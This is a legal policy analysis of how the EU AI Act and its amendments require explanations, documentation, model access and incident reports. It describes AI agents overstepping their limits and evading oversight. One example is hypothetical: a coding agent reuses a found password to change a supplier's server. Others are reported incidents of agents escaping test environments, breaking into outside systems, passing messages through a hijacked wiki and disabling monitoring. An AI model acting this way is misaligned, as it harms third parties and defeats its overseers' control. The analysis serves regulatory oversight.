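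The Act requires the vendor to have a written agreement on information and technical access with its suppliers, including the developer of the base model. Breaking either set of duties can now lead to a fine. The agreement must reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which leaves the parties to negotiate how much the developer reveals about its training data. The agreement is also the vendor's best chance to secure what a later investigation would need, such as a promise that the developer will keep the exact version of the base model available.

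### What an authority can examine

Before selling the system, the vendor must prepare the technical documentation that Annex IV describes. The documentation includes the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is "designed to optimise for", and the origin, selection and labelling of the training data. The vendor must also explain how it used any model that another company had trained.

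In the lender's case, the entry on optimisation should show that the vendor trained the model to match past officers' decisions rather than predict repayment. An authority might learn more from that line than from the rest of the file, because it suggests that the new system could repeat the officers' lending habits. The entry on data should mention the recession years.

Annex IV also requires a description of "the relevance of the different parameters". A lawyer would probably read "parameters" as factors such as debt and income, but an engineer would read it as the model's weights. Nobody can state the relevance of each of several billion weights, so guidance should adopt the lawyer's reading. If a provider instead described the model's logic through a circuit, the authority would face the problem that Mahale found in GPT-2, where equally defensible methods produced contradictory statements.

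Under the Omnibus, small and medium-sized firms, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may give the Annex IV information in simplified form, using a template that the Commission has to produce. Many vendors that fine-tune models for lenders would qualify. The template could therefore determine how much authorities routinely learn about fine-tuning, so it would be sensible to keep the questions about optimisation and data selection in it.

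#### Datasets first, source code last

Article 74(12) gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, full access to a high-risk system's documentation and the datasets used to develop it. This access must be relevant to their tasks and limited to what is necessary, and it can be remote. For systems that banks use, the authority is usually the national financial supervisor.

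For the lender's model, Article 74(12) clearly covers the 20,000 loan files, but less clearly the developer's original text, which the vendor does not hold. It also does not expressly let the authority order the retraining test that would show how the recession files affected the model. The authority could still ask the vendor to run that test as evidence that the system complies.

The files also have to exist when the authority asks for them. Article 18 makes providers keep technical documentation for ten years, but its list of what they must keep does not include the datasets. The vendor could therefore delete the loan files for good privacy reasons and keep only a description of them. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to order companies under its supervision to retain data, and national authorities would benefit from an equally explicit power.

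Article 74(13) gives an authority access to the source code only on a reasoned request. The code must be necessary for assessing whether the system complies, and the authority must have exhausted testing and checks based on the data and documents, or found them insufficient. These conditions follow the necessity step of the legal proportionality test.

The order makes sense for conventional software, where the code contains the rules the program follows. A neural network's code mostly describes how to run a set of weights, and the same few thousand lines could run a model that refuses everyone or one that refuses no one. An authority that reached this last stage could therefore read all the code without finding the 40% limit.

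It therefore matters whether "source code" includes weights, and the Act suggests that it may not. As a last resort, Annex VII gives notified bodies (the independent organisations that assess some systems before sale) access to "trained models", including their relevant parameters, which here must mean weights. Article 74(13) has no such wording. Providers normally assess credit systems themselves before sale, so no notified body would examine the lender's model either.

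An authority that can't suppress an internal feature without the model's weights could fall back on its general power to demand technical information under the EU's product safety rules. It could also let the vendor run the experiment under supervision. The AI Office has a clearer legal basis for the systems it supervises, which include most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. It can order a company to "provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". Like the rest of the Act, this power does not specify a level of detail, so the quality of the answer will depend on how precisely the AI Office states its question.

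Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documentation is not enough to determine whether a system discriminates, Article 77 lets these bodies request technical testing of the system. Testing would be more useful than access to source code for investigating the neighbourhood effect in the mortgage experiment, because testers could submit paired applications.

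When several AI systems contribute to a decision, the authority also has to decide what counts as the system it is examining. According to Kowalski, the draft guidelines classify AI systems as one system if their joint outputs influence an individual decision. The lender's model and the service that reads bank statements could therefore count as a single high-risk system. Treating them as one would have helped the applicant whose debt payments the service had overstated.

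### When the rules apply

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication, according to Cooley's *digital ai omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Without it, the main duties for high-risk systems would have started on 2 August. The dates below follow the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* and the Omnibus's rules for existing systems.

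| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 and Annex IV, for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| The same rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Articles 74 and 86 | 2 August 2026, unchanged |
| Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

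The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but a refused applicant cannot yet make much use of it. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides about the proposal that became the Omnibus, explains that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, because that article defines the category. Article 86 may therefore be in force, according to the slides, but does "not yet have practical effect". The slides are not binding, but their reasoning fits the final text, which postpones Article 6 and leaves Article 86 unchanged. The right should start to work for credit decisions on 2 December 2027.

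Even then, some applicants may have to wait longer. Under the Omnibus, the Act covers a system already on the market at that date only if its design later changes significantly. A system counts as already on the market if the provider had sold the first unit of that type and model by then. A vendor that sold one copy in November 2027 could therefore sell the same version to new lenders in 2029 without meeting the requirements. The exemption applies to "operators", which includes deployers, so as worded it also removes the lender's duty under Article 86. Vendors of language models tend to replace them often, which should limit the delay, but a lender with an old and stable scoring system could remain exempt for years.

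These dates do not affect the GDPR right, but a second set of amendments, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and which covers privacy law, could change it. The draft would let companies refuse access requests that abuse the GDPR for purposes other than data protection. Contesting an automated decision is itself a GDPR right, so companies should not be able to refuse a request like CK's, though they might try. The European Parliament was still considering the proposal in August 2026, according to Kowalski.

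### The missing guidance

The Omnibus gives the late arrival of standards and guidance as a reason for the delay. Little of what has appeared since helps with explanations. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission released draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, and other guidelines are to cover the requirements themselves. Kowalski expected the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026.

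The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include rules on transparency and human oversight, and on Articles 25 and 26, which cover the supply chain and deployers' duties. It does not require guidelines on Article 86. The Commission may still issue them, as BEUC has requested, but it has no deadline for doing so.

Harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are the other expected source of detail. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The bodies have been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. In its slides, the Commission stressed that such standards are voluntary and promised guidelines well before December 2027 for areas where the standards are late.

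Those guidelines could settle much of what Articles 13 and 14 leave open without naming a technical method. They could require a provider to state which contrast its explanations address and to report how those explanations score on a prediction test. The provider could then choose SHAP, counterfactuals or a readable scorecard, and a lender could compare the results before buying.

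## General-purpose models and serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The vendor built its lending system on another company's general-purpose model, whose developer has its own duties under the AI Act. These duties do not depend on the high-risk category, so the delay to December 2027 does not affect them. They have applied to new models since August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). A developer may have to produce up to three documents.

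| Document | Who produces it | Who sees it | Causes it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary of training content | All developers | Anyone | Sources of training data |
| Model documentation | All developers, except those of most open-source models | Authorities on request, and in part the firms that build on the model | Training stages, design choices and their reasons |
| Model Report | Developers of the most capable models who follow the EU's code of practice | The Commission's AI Office | Intended behaviour, system prompts, test results and an outline of training |

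### Training data and design choices

Under the Commission's 2025 template for the public summary, developers name the large public datasets they used and the websites that supplied the most text. They also state whether they trained on licensed data, their users' data or text generated by other models. They give the total amount of training data only in broad bands, and the top band for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens".

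A newspaper could learn from the summary that a developer had copied its website, but nobody could use the summary to trace a particular output. The entry on machine-written text is more useful for finding causes, because the developer must name the model that wrote the text if that model is on the market. An investigator who suspected that a trait had passed from one model to another, as in the experiment with number sequences, would then know which model to examine, but not what instructions it had received.

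The documentation form also covers the main stages of training, the key design choices, the reasons for them and what the developer optimised the model for. OpenAI's signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings would belong there. But a developer might write only that it "used human feedback to make the model more helpful", without saying how much weight the ratings had. The vendor would receive information about the training data but not about optimisation, so it could not warn the lender about such a signal.

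The vendor's fine-tuning falls outside these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training on 20,000 loan files would use far less. The recession files therefore appear only in the vendor's technical documentation for a high-risk system.

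### Intended behaviour and system prompts

The Act places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks of large-scale harm that come with the most advanced capabilities. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out in its Safety and Security chapter how developers of these models can show that they comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Commission expects a developer that does not sign to explain how its own measures meet the Act's requirements.

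Before releasing a model, a signatory to the Code sends the AI Office a Model Report. Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe how the developer intends the model to behave. That includes the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and the system prompt. The Code doesn't specify how detailed the principles must be, or which prompt to send when a model has several.

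Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed four criteria for judging these descriptions:

- They include every intended behaviour that could significantly affect systemic risk. An early version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models contained no principles about how independently a model should act.
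- They state each principle in enough detail to show its effect on that risk. A ban on helping people obtain chemical weapons leaves open whether the model may give general facts about them.
- They explain how the model should handle significant conflicts, such as honesty against withholding dangerous information. OpenAI's specification contains over 800 pairs of principles that could conflict, and Chan would not require an answer for each.
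- They include the system prompts for all the developer's own products. The prompt for Grok 4's chat product had an instruction about non-partisan answers that the version for software developers lacked.

Chan derives all four from the single purpose of helping the AI Office judge whether a developer's safety measures are appropriate. This is a sensible way to set the level of detail because it ties each demand to an aim. Its weakness is that the developer usually knows best which details could affect the risk and may leave some out. Chan suggests looking for omissions by comparing the description with the developer's advertisements, its tests, and prompts that outsiders have extracted from its products.

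After an incident, the AI Office could use a developer's description of a model's intended behaviour to ask why the model acted as it did rather than as intended. The description itself does not explain what the model did.

The fourth criterion does not cover prompts that other firms write. Chan thinks the Code is unlikely to require them, because a developer can't foresee them before release. The AI Office would therefore not receive the lender's sentence about existing debt or the vendor's hidden instructions. It could also miss text that the developer's own software later adds to a prompt, as happened with Grok in July 2025.

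### Training methods and internal evidence

The Code requires little detail about training. The Model Report needs only a "high-level description" of how the developer built the model, including the training method and data and how they differ from those of the developer's other models. On request, the AI Office can also get detailed descriptions of the architecture, the systems that use the model, the evaluations and the safety measures, but training is not on that list. Training best explained GPT-4o's flattery, but the Code requires little more information about it than the documentation form for ordinary models does.

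The rules on testing require that the teams evaluating a model have adequate access to it, including "as appropriate" its internal activity, its gradients and its written reasoning. Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which matches the first two steps of legal proportionality. An evaluator would have a strong claim to a model's internal activity if they suspected that it behaves differently when tested, but a weak one if they only needed to know whether it can write malware.

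Under the Code, 20 business days is also a suitable minimum for most evaluations, far longer than the outside examiners of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had.

The Code does not require a developer to explain an output through features or circuits. But a developer that uses internal evidence in an evaluation must report the result if it helps to explain a systemic risk. A developer that never examines its model's internals has no such results to report. Leaving this examination optional seems acceptable for circuits, since analysts can reach contradictory descriptions of the same behaviour. It is harder to defend for internal signs that a model has recognised a test, because behaviour alone may not reveal them.

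### One incident through the report form

A signatory must send the AI Office an initial report when its model is involved in a serious incident. The report is due within two days of the signatory learning of the model's involvement if the incident irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The signatory must report even if it only suspects that the model caused the harm. The Commission has since published a template for these reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

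In a hypothetical incident, a retailer asks a coding agent to repair its ordering software and adds, "Don't stop until it works." The agent finds a supplier's password in an old log file, logs in to the supplier's server and changes a setting there. The repair succeeds, but the change exposes 60,000 households' addresses online. The developer could fill in the Code's nine items as follows.

| Item | Entry |
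|---|---|
| Dates | 3 to 9 March |
| Harm and victims | Exposure of 60,000 households' addresses |
| Chain of events | Failed repair, discovery of the password, login, changed setting, exposure |
| Model | Name and version |
| Material on the model's involvement | The agent's run record and the supplier's server logs |
| Response | The developer blocked logins with passwords that the user had not supplied |
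| Advice to authorities | Warn other firms that use coding agents |
| Root cause analysis | To follow |
| Related patterns | Four near misses since January |

The first seven items belong in the initial report, which in this case is due within five days. The root cause analysis can come later, and must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, "including the inputs used and any failures or circumventions" of safety measures. The developer could stop at any of the points below and still give a true account.

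| Where the analysis stops | Finding | Change it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The agent logged in with the supplier's password | Block that login |
| User's input | The log contained a password, and the user said not to stop | The retailer cleans its logs |
| Safety measure | The monitor looked for malware but not for borrowed passwords | Extend the monitor |
| System prompt | The developer had told the agent to "work around obstacles" | Rewrite the sentence |
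| Training | The reward signal scored finished repairs, however the agent achieved them | Change the signal and retrain |
| Internal feature | A pattern that usually precedes a refusal stayed weak | Watch for this in later runs |

Samwald and colleagues define "including" to mean that the list after it is a minimum. The developer must therefore cover the inputs and the failed monitor, and probably the system prompt, since the model receives it as input. It is less clear whether the developer must also cover training. The reward signal contributed to the output, but the Code does not mention it, and the level of detail only has to suit the severity of the incident.

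A report that explained only the monitor's role would lead to a quick fix, but that might not prevent the next incident, in which the agent could use a colleague's open session instead of a password. The four near misses are a good reason to examine the agent's training too, because they suggest that the behaviour is a tendency rather than the result of one log file. The AI Office could make this explicit by asking why the agent used the password instead of asking the retailer for help, which a description of the monitor would not explain.

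The final report is due within 60 days of the incident being "resolved". Samwald and colleagues define an incident as resolved once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce related risks. The definition does not mention finding the cause, so a developer could extend its monitor, declare the incident resolved and submit an analysis that does not identify the cause. If the developer leaves the incident open, it must send updates at least every four weeks, but the final report has no deadline.

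### The "but for" test for high-risk systems

A serious incident with the lender's system would fall under a separate procedure in Article 73, because the system is high-risk. The vendor would report it to a national authority, not the AI Office.

The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* uses a "but for" test. A malfunction caused a harm if, without it, the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred, or probably would not have. The cause can be indirect, as when a credit scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable and a lender refuses them a loan for that reason.

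This test concerns the link between the malfunction and the harm. It doesn't help determine what caused the malfunction, which the Act only requires the provider to investigate. In the case of the paid-off car loan, the test would link the wrong debt figure to the refusal, but the vendor would still have to find out why the bank-statement service had counted the loan.

"But for" tests also work poorly when there is a backup cause, such as Billy's rock or the lender's fixed rule. If the model wrongly refuses an applicant whom that rule would have refused anyway, the vendor could argue that the mistake caused no harm. The words "in its concrete form" help when the backup would have produced a noticeably different harm, but here the two refusals could look identical. An authority that wants to learn about faults would do better to ask for a report whenever the malfunction was enough by itself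 to cause the harm.

The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* limits reports about fundamental rights to large-scale infringements, so one mistaken refusal would probably not qualify. But one of its examples resembles the mortgage experiment, in which a lending model uses postcodes and systematically rejects people from mostly minority neighbourhoods.

The Code would be better with a rule from Article 73 that bars a provider from altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of an incident's causes before telling the authorities. The draft's examples of such changes include software updates, changes to log files and overwritten training data. The provider must give notice but does not need permission, so the rule need not delay an urgent fix by much. The Code requires developers to keep their incident documents for at least five years, but it does not require them to preserve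 the system as it was. A developer could therefore change the prompt within hours and leave investigators unable to reproduce the failure.

The European Commission published the draft guidance on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Like Article 86, the reporting duty probably has no practical effect on lending systems until December 2027.

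### The Commission's power to evaluate a model

The developer chooses what to write in an incident report, but Article 92 lets the AI Office test a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office may do this to check compliance if the information it has already requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

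The Commission can request access to a model through an API, the interface software uses to send it queries, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 is worded more broadly than Article 74, which makes source code a last resort. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" could cover an interface that lets evaluators read or alter a model's internal activity, or the model's weights. But Article 92 names neither, and a developer could challenge such a request as disproportionate.

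In the password incident, evaluators could use the model access granted by Article 92 to rerun the agent with and without the phrase "work around obstacles". It is unclear whether they could also use it to test the reward signal, because Article 92 does not mention training files or repeated training runs. The AI Office could demand information about the signal under Article 91, its general power to request documents, but only the developer could retrain the model. A request to retrain would be easier to justify if the Code had made the developer commit in advance to keeping what is needed to do it.

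### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Two incidents from that summer became the first test of how far the powers extend. An OpenAI agent left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations.

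According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had both volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January, but the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

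The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, who believes the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Küsters also concluded in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably fell outside the reporting duty.

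The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, which could weaken the exemption. The legal answer may therefore depend partly on which model did what. That could be hard to establish because, according to Küsters, technical details presented in August showed many copies of the models sharing ways to break in. An investigator would need to know which copy found each weakness and which copies used it. A report on a single agent's outputs could miss this exchange.

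Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has publicly described three topics: security, external evaluation and monitoring. These are reasonable places to start, since a secure test environment would have stopped the agents whatever led them to attack. But from information on these topics, the Commission would learn only why nothing stopped the agents. It would still need an explanation of why they broke into other organisations' systems during a test.

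The Commission's comments on another incident had a similar emphasis. OpenAI had reported that its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. A Commission spokesperson said that companies must be "quite precise and accurate about the measures" they plan to take, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A company can describe its measures precisely without knowing what caused the incident, but it then has less reason to expect them to work.

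A developer may not know the cause of an incident. For example, if an agent treats a routine instruction as permission to switch off its developer's monitoring, the developer could identify the instruction and the safeguard that failed, but still not know why the agent interpreted the instruction that way. Calling the agent "too persistent" would name the behaviour but do little to explain it.

The Code lets a developer record that it does not yet have some of the required information, and admitting this is more useful to the AI Office than offering a plausible guess. When a developer reports missing information, the AI Office should ask it to preserve the exact model version, the run records and the training settings so that someone can look for the cause later.
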